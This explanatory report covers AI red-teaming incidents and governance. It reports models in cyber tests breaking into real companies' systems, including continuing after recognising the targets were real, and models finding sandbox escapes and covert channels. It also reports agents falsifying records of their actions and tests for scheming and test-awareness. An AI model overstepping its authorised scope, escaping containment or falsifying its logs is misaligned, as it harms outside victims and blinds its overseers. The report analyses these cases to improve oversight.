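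These models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests, had set it up with a live connection. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and it blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) reports Irregular's account of this case. In a second incident, a model put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

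Anthropic considers the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the open connection, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated also removes a reason to hold back. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. Conventional red teams get this information in their rules of engagement.

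Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said that no model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky programs. Because a fault at one contractor exposed outsiders to two developers' models, a developer that hires a contractor should still check for itself that the test environment is closed.

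### Delays, costs and a lawsuit

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day its review began. OpenAI at first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using online tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

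The new monitoring also requires a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the amount used by the model activity being monitored. The delays affected safety work too, although OpenAI gave that work priority when it moved projects to more secure environments.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's admission that a team saw warning signs in May could matter to that claim. If candid reports become evidence against the companies that publish them, other developers may be less candid in theirs. But people also need a way to hold a developer responsible when its tests damage their systems.

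### Containment before testing

Anthropic concludes that running a model without its usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. A test should therefore start only once containment is confirmed. For the email assistant, someone could try to send a message from a test mailbox to an outside address, confirm that it doesn't arrive, and repeat the check whenever an engineer changes the setup. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped it find its problem sooner.

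In September, after an earlier round of repairs, a misconfiguration briefly gave an internal OpenAI research model limited internet access, and the company again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1 with additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. OpenAI now bars internet access during the training of these models.

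OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes offline environments for training and evaluation, with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models red-team these barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one), new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the July incident on site, reported further vulnerabilities the same week.

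It is better for a company to find such holes itself than to learn of them from a victim. But a model that can find these holes can also exploit them, so this kind of red teaming needs another barrier outside the one under attack.

Offline tests are less realistic. Testers can't see what a model would do with the live web, and the model may more easily recognise a test that uses an artificial copy of the internet. Anthropic wants developers to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. A reasonable compromise would be to measure dangerous hacking ability offline and allow internet access only when the model keeps its safeguards and someone is monitoring the test.

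### Who can start or stop a run

Removing a model's safeguards for a test is a management decision that someone should have to sign off on. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta authorises reduced guardrails during evaluations. In its August account, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart, but it didn't name the people who would have those powers.

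By late September, OpenAI wanted to go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The documents are most useful if the person approving them isn't waiting for the run's results.

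Stopping a run also takes time. Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Once somebody gives the order, OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards OpenAI published in November. According to the same report, work stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

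The automatic stop is important because human judgement is slow. Raising an alert and deciding how to respond could together take an hour, and the harmful software in Anthropic's second incident ran on 15 systems in about that time. False alarms will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but that does much less harm than a break-in.

### Handling dangerous findings

A full report has to include enough detail to reproduce the finding, so a report of a working attack or of accurate advice about a weapon is dangerous too. The company can keep it in a restricted system for the few people who have to confirm and fix the problem, and give everyone else a summary of the severity, the affected versions and the progress of the fix. Executives usually need only the summary, but someone they trust should have read the full report.

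Outside testers need similar rules. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest measures such as vetting the assessors, supervising their work and limiting what they can take away. The developer could redact sensitive details from a public report, but not conclusions it dislikes. The assessors would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions, so readers know when something important is missing.

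Testing on some subjects requires government help. US law treats much information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, so a company may not be able to lawfully check whether a model's answer is right. Government specialists with security clearances can. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to assess its models for nuclear risks and build a filter for worrying conversations.

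OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, from May 2025, UK AISI staff tested the company's protections against biological misuse, including unreleased safeguards and models with some guardrails removed. They also saw OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week and supplied more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI made repairs, and the institute tested again. This access gave the testers information that real attackers wouldn't have, which made the search for vulnerabilities faster but also made it harder to judge how easily an outsider could repeat the attacks.

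The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A company should therefore be cautious about circulating a report of a flaw, even if the flaw looks harmless on its own.

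### Telling the people affected

A developer whose test harms outsiders has to tell them promptly, since they may need to change passwords or look for damage. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday. After its models exploited a software flaw, OpenAI told the software's maker. By late October, it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

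Developers disagree about when to tell the public about incidents. Willison (2026) discusses a Wall Street Journal report that Google knew in July of three cases where its model had entered real companies' systems, but disclosed them only when the newspaper asked. Google said the cases didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped once it determined the companies were real.

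Publishing an incident helps other developers find the same fault. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement, and it found break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. A small incident may not warrant a press release if the affected companies already know about it, but developers could still share its cause while leaving out the victim's name and the details an attacker would need. Anthropic did something similar when it promised a redacted transcript of one incident and withheld the others to protect the organisations involved.

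### What testers may not do

A company can authorise people to attack its own systems but not anyone else's. The main computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain prohibit unauthorised access, so the test of the email assistant excludes the email provider's servers. These laws generally also require intent, so it is unclear how they apply when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack.

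Some material is illegal to produce, even for a tester trying to make a model safer. In Britain, creating or possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, including when the images are AI-generated. A developer could check whether a filter blocks a request without running the image generator, but it wouldn't learn what the generator would produce if the filter failed.

In November 2025, the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to address this. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can make such images. The government also planned to have experts design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. The NSPCC, a children's charity, objected that testing should be compulsory. Authorisation would at least remove a legal reason for not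 testing, but it wouldn't protect a tester in another country, so an international company would still have to choose carefully where to do this work.

### Protection for good-faith testers

People who test a model without an invitation may break the developer's terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. The US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover testing a chatbot for bias or bad medical advice.

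*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. They would also avoid suspending those researchers' accounts, and might let an independent body decide who qualifies. OpenAI gave UK AISI something like the second protection when it switched off account bans during the biological tests, but independent researchers can't count on this.

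Criminals could pose as researchers. Independent screening would help, and a developer could still act against anyone who used a flaw to cause harm. A company that offers a safe harbour can give up only its own legal claims. It can't authorise an attack on another firm's computers, make illegal images lawful or prevent a prosecution.

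## How can an internal red team stay independent of the developers?

Employees don't need a safe harbour to attack their own company's model, but the company that pays them also wants to release it. This can affect their work even if nobody tells them to go easy on the model. A tester who knows that the launch is the next day may find reasons to call a serious flaw moderate. The Defense Science Board found a similar problem in some military red teams.

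### Four kinds of independence

A team can report to the right person and still have little control over its work. The email assistant's four testers could lose their independence in any of these ways:

| Kind of independence | Question to ask | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who hires, promotes and dismisses the testers? | The head of the email product does, and that person's bonus depends on the launch date |
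| Budget and scope | Who decides how long they test and what they leave out? | The product manager cuts the two weeks to one |
| Control of findings | Who can change a report before executives read it? | "Leaks private mail" becomes "unexpected sharing in rare cases" |
| Escalation | Can testers go over the head of a manager who dismisses a finding? | The manager accepts the risk and nobody more senior hears about it |

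Testers who report to the head of security may still rely on the product team for accounts, computing power and time. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, said on leaving in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised that research a fifth of the computing power it had secured when it made the promise. Leike's team did research, but a red team that runs tens of thousands of automated attacks also needs scarce computing power.

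A company can control findings by limiting what its staff may publish. Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that prepared for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 to work with fewer constraints. He complained that the company was increasingly restricting what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). Editing an internal report can do more immediate harm, because executives may then approve a launch without knowing what the testers found. A simple precaution is to keep the testers' original wording and severity rating beside any later change, and to record who made the change.

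### What distance costs

A red team far from the developers may lack the access it needs. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave four teams three days to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. The sample is small, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal.

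Testers who work beside the developers learn why the developers believe a safeguard works, and may stop checking whether it does. They also work to the same launch date, and may not want to delay their colleagues' work.

Microsoft's central red team moves between products, so it probably has less at stake in any one launch, but it has to learn each new product. A developer whose business depends on one flagship model can't rotate its testers across products in this way. Many employees also own shares in their company, so giving testers a separate manager doesn't remove their financial interest in a successful release.

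The US Navy avoided much of this trade-off by giving its submarine red team close access but having it report to an outside boss. An AI developer could do the same by letting testers work alongside the training team while someone outside that team decides their pay and promotion.

### Where the teams sit

According to Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement, its Frontier Red Team is part of the policy organisation, separate from the teams that train and sell the models. This shields it somewhat from pressure to meet launch dates. But a policy organisation also deals with governments and cares about the company's reputation, which may create other pressures. Other Anthropic teams test models too, and it isn't clear from the advertisement who sets the red team's budget or who can edit its findings.

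In 2025, OpenAI put all of its safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. It isn't publicly clear who OpenAI's red teamers report to or how that has changed since.

Google DeepMind's accounts of its Gemini models in 2024 and 2025 describe "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the model development team. They gave the developers only high-level findings and withheld the test prompts, so that nobody could train a model to pass those tests. This kind of independence is useful whoever the testers report to. Google also has a separate AI red team, which in 2023 it described as closely aligned with its conventional security red teams. Its public descriptions don't make clear which executive, if any,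 oversees both.

On its security website, Microsoft describes its AI Red Team as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI, which deals with harms such as biased or distressing content. Microsoft does not say in that description who the team reports to. How the red team and the product teams divide their work is clearer than how separate their managers are.

Meta's structure is the hardest to determine. Its red teamers have spoken about their work at conferences, but the company doesn't appear to have said publicly who they report to. It also reorganised its AI work under Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, so older descriptions may no longer apply.

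### A second team that argues back

Some developers ask one internal team to criticise another's risk assessment. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage the company's work, along with reviews of the report by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR. Both reviewers accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low, but questioned parts of the argument and evidence.

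Publishing the internal criticism was good practice because readers could see where the company's own staff had doubts. It is harder to tell how well the review worked, since two Anthropic teams might agree because the assessment was sound or because they shared a mistaken assumption. METR's agreement makes a shared mistake less likely, though METR relied on information from Anthropic.

A developer could test its reviewers by giving them an old assessment with a serious error in it and seeing whether they notice. If they miss it, the developer shouldn't rely much on their approval of a new assessment.

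### Officers and board committees

Some companies make one person accountable for applying their safety framework. Anthropic calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan was senior enough to get decisions carried out, but he also helped lead the research that produced the models. An officer with no part in that research would have less of a conflict of interest, but probably also less influence.

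A named role also depends on the person in it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of preparedness, left that post in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team at the company. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had helped prepare the new version of the safety framework and would probably stay involved in some way. Outsiders had known him as the person responsible for preparedness and learned that he had changed jobs only afterward, though this doesn't show that the company's testing suffered.

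A board committee is less tied to the launch schedule than developers are. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and later said the committee could delay a release. Its chair, Professor Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or asked for changes, because its proceedings were confidential. The committee's power may have made executives more careful, but the public can't tell. The committee also relies on employees to bring it bad news.

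### Channels for raising concerns

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports, they asked AI companies to support open criticism and to protect people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

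Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous internal reporting channel and regular updates on what happens to their reports. The law also prohibits retaliation against those staff for reporting certain dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company who can investigate. It doesn't give them a general right to take confidential information to an outside testing organisation.

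A warning from staff may achieve little, as the months before the Hugging Face break-in show. In October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI that two of its employees had told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives had replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that the letter took this account from The New York Times. The Democrats complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

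A better reporting channel might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the significance of the warning signs another team saw in May, but it wouldn't have helped the two employees, because executives heard their warning and prioritized the schedule. In such cases, a company needs someone who isn't responsible for delivering a launch and can order a delay, or at least require the executives to explain in writing why they refuse to delay.

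### How banks do it

Banks faced a similar conflict of interest long before AI developers did. A trading desk may build a model that estimates how much money it could lose, and a lower estimate may let it take bigger risks. US regulators' 2011 guidance on such models therefore called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It said that the people who validate a model should generally not develop or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The guidance allowed developers to do some of the checking if an independent person reviewed those checks.

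Internal auditors, who check whether the bank's controls work, have stronger protection. Federal standards from 2014 for large national banks required the board's audit committee to approve the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay, so a business manager who disliked an audit couldn't replace the chief auditor without the committee's approval.

Formal separation didn't prevent the "London Whale" losses at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when trades by the bank's investment office lost more than $6 billion. Earlier that year, the office had adopted a new model that roughly halved its estimated risk. A separate group had approved the model, but the bank later found that this group had been under pressure to finish quickly and may therefore have missed flaws. Staff had to copy figures between spreadsheets by hand, and an error in one calculation made the risk look smaller.

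An AI developer could apply the rule for chief auditors and have a board committee appoint the head of the red team, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. That would address the problem of whom the team reports to and make findings easier to escalate. The committee would also have to protect the team's time and budget, since JPMorgan's reviewers felt rushed even though they were separate from the traders. Banks also have the advantage that government examiners can inspect their models and the work of the people who check them.

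### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

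OpenAI said the three had violated its policies by mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company later said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

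The researchers published a four-page letter on October 8 denying any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. Each described the reasons differently:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
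- Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked.
- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

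According to later reports, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with disappearing messages between them and a different outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The House Democrats, who called them "apparent whistleblowers", asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

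The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same secrets. It also had reason to worry about security, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. But Redwood had helped investigate the July incident at OpenAI's invitation, so contact with its staff wasn't suspicious in itself. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) also wrote to OpenAI in September about reports that the company may have limited METR and Redwood's audit.

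An earlier case also involved a dispute over motive. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

The dismissal of the three researchers, whatever they did, gives other employees a reason to be cautious with outside testers. An employee in Korbak's position has to protect the company's secrets and give investigators enough information to do their work. If it is unclear what the employee may share, the safest course is to share as little as possible. The researchers said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up, though there is no independent evidence of how many felt that way.

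OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving every employee who works with outside testers a written list of what they may share and an official channel that keeps a record. Someone outside the employee's management should rule quickly on doubtful cases. If the company still dismisses one of these employees, it should give its reasons in writing and let a board committee review the evidence in private.

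The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised.

Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This may make employees less afraid that a casual remark will end up in a public report. OpenAI can also decline to confirm something embarrassing, but Apollo may then say that the company declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

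## What do outside testers add, and on what terms?

Outside testers don't depend on the developer for promotion, so they have less to lose than an employee does by reporting an unwelcome result. But the developer still decides what testers can see, and often what they can publish. Readers need to know these terms to judge how much an outside report is worth.

### Testing from a distance

Most outside testers are government institutes or non-profit organisations. They get a remote connection to a nearly finished model, run their own tests and report the results to the developer. OpenAI has used this arrangement since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outside organisations tested whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, scheme against its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or attack computer systems. Those working on cybersecurity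 and biology had versions with and without safeguards. Several others could read the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

Outsiders can also check a developer's methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff trained a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few organisations outside the largest developers could repeat that work, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. In a third arrangement, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on models that didn't refuse, and scored how much the answers would help a novice.

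Remote testing has led to repairs, including those OpenAI made after the American and British institutes reported flaws in its safeguards. It can also provide early warning. Charnock and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and UK AISI which found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and at controlling what it wrote. Both abilities could make misbehaviour harder to catch, because developers rely on reading this reasoning. Specialists can also compare successive models on the same questions. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reported tests that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints on deception, scheming and sabotage.

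The contracts limit what the public learns. Excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing research from their work, and treated both an unreleased model's output and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo and Irregular all published reports after such reviews. The published reports don't show whether OpenAI ever refused approval.

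### What remote testers miss

A remote tester could send hostile messages to the email assistant and count how often it leaks private mail. But the tester wouldn't learn whether a leak sets off an alarm at the company, or whether anyone reads the alarms. The developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the copy would quickly go out of date, because staff keep changing the models' tools, permissions and monitoring.

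Testing only the finished model can also miss behavior that was visible in earlier versions. During one phase of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Later training can make such statements disappear, either because the model no longer reasons that way or because it no longer writes that reasoning down. Someone who sees only the final checkpoint can't tell which. Apollo Research gives this as one reason for wanting access throughout development.

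Document reviews can fill some of the gaps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. For the review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might work against their developers. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered METR's detailed questionnaire. METR could therefore study models the public hadn't seen. But it could learn from the questionnaire only what each company knew about itself and was willing to share.

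### Seven choices for an embedded assessment

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company and can check such answers for themselves. Other industries have long done this. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners maintain a continuous presence at the largest American banks. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that developers and assessors should settle before they begin:

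| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | How the company monitors its own AI agents; what limits those agents; whether its models are aligned | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they get information? | Using internal systems; talking to staff; reading documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
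| When do they come? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | If they can't stay continuously, on a schedule, with extra visits after incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that they came; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
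| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; the government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if the company fails to act |

Assessors need several kinds of information because each can mislead. A policy may state that the company monitors all of its agents, while a test of the live system shows that some aren't monitored. An employee may know why but keep quiet in front of an assessor, or move the discussion to a channel the assessor can't read. Charnock and colleagues also suggest asking technical staff whether they expect today's alignment methods to work in three, six and twelve months. The answers would be opinions, but from people who know the methods well.

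A fixed visit is easy to plan, but assessors who find something unexpected on the last day may not have time to investigate it. Assessors who stay continuously can check that repairs work, but they may grow too close to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors who aren't embedded review the findings from time to time, a precaution that seems to take little effort.

If the developer chooses the timing, it can invite assessors when it expects a good result. Food inspectors avoid this problem by arriving unannounced. That would be harder at an AI company, where assessors need vetting, laptops and accounts before they can do much, but a developer could complete those steps in advance and let the assessors choose the day.

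Besides redactions, Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would let it suppress the reports the public most needs.

### The first two cases

The first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that access helped the tester find it.

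However, the exercise was small. Charnock and colleagues note that METR does not report testing what happens after the monitors flag something, such as whether the warning reaches a person in time. The exercise was also a single visit, with only a tentative plan for another, and Anthropic's monitoring will have changed since.

The second case was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. They planned two days at OpenAI and spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to answer questions and address problems in drafts of their report. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, too much for a few people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Model use for the analysis cost roughly $400,000.

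The outside testers couldn't question the model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had used methods of falsifying the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts the testers reviewed. Their account is more credible than one from OpenAI alone would have been, but it depended on incomplete records that OpenAI supplied.

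### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised the evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

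Ten days later, OpenAI added detail in a document listing four areas for assessment and seven principles. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants outsiders to check its safety cases, including whether staff followed the conditions in them and whether training rewarded deception. It also wants outsiders to test its safeguards with some inside knowledge of how they work. OpenAI writes that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions".

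Under these principles, developers get time to fix problems before publication and can ask for redactions. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave. METR and Apollo had worked with OpenAI before.

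| Assessor | Subject | Main arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training | Embedded researchers report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
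| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

Apollo will examine four claims from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about detection deserves the most attention because, if it is false, a lack of known attempts would be weak evidence that models haven't made any.

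OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce also controls its own report, subject to OpenAI's requests to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is a serious restriction, because access to internal models is one of the main reasons for embedding assessors.

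The full version of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI will see the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, directly if necessary. But the committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so the public may never learn what it did about the findings.

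Apollo faces limits on talking to OpenAI staff as well as on publishing their unconfirmed statements. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to complain about a manager is unlikely to accept that condition, especially after the recent dismissals. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

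OpenAI also has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods. In other industries, such a period limits the jobs an inspector can take after an assignment. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. These checks are reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but they also let OpenAI reject its sharper critics. Assessors should report any rejections and the reasons for them.

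Apollo Research and Transluce both have the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo calls this a "meta-transparency" right and regards it as essential to the pilot. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The right to describe these limits is probably the most useful term in the agreements, because it lets readers see where important evidence is missing.

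### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions.

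METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

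METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check whether METR chose the right one. In its report on four companies earlier in the year, METR had said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. A company is likely to want to keep more of the evidence secret as assessors investigate it more deeply.

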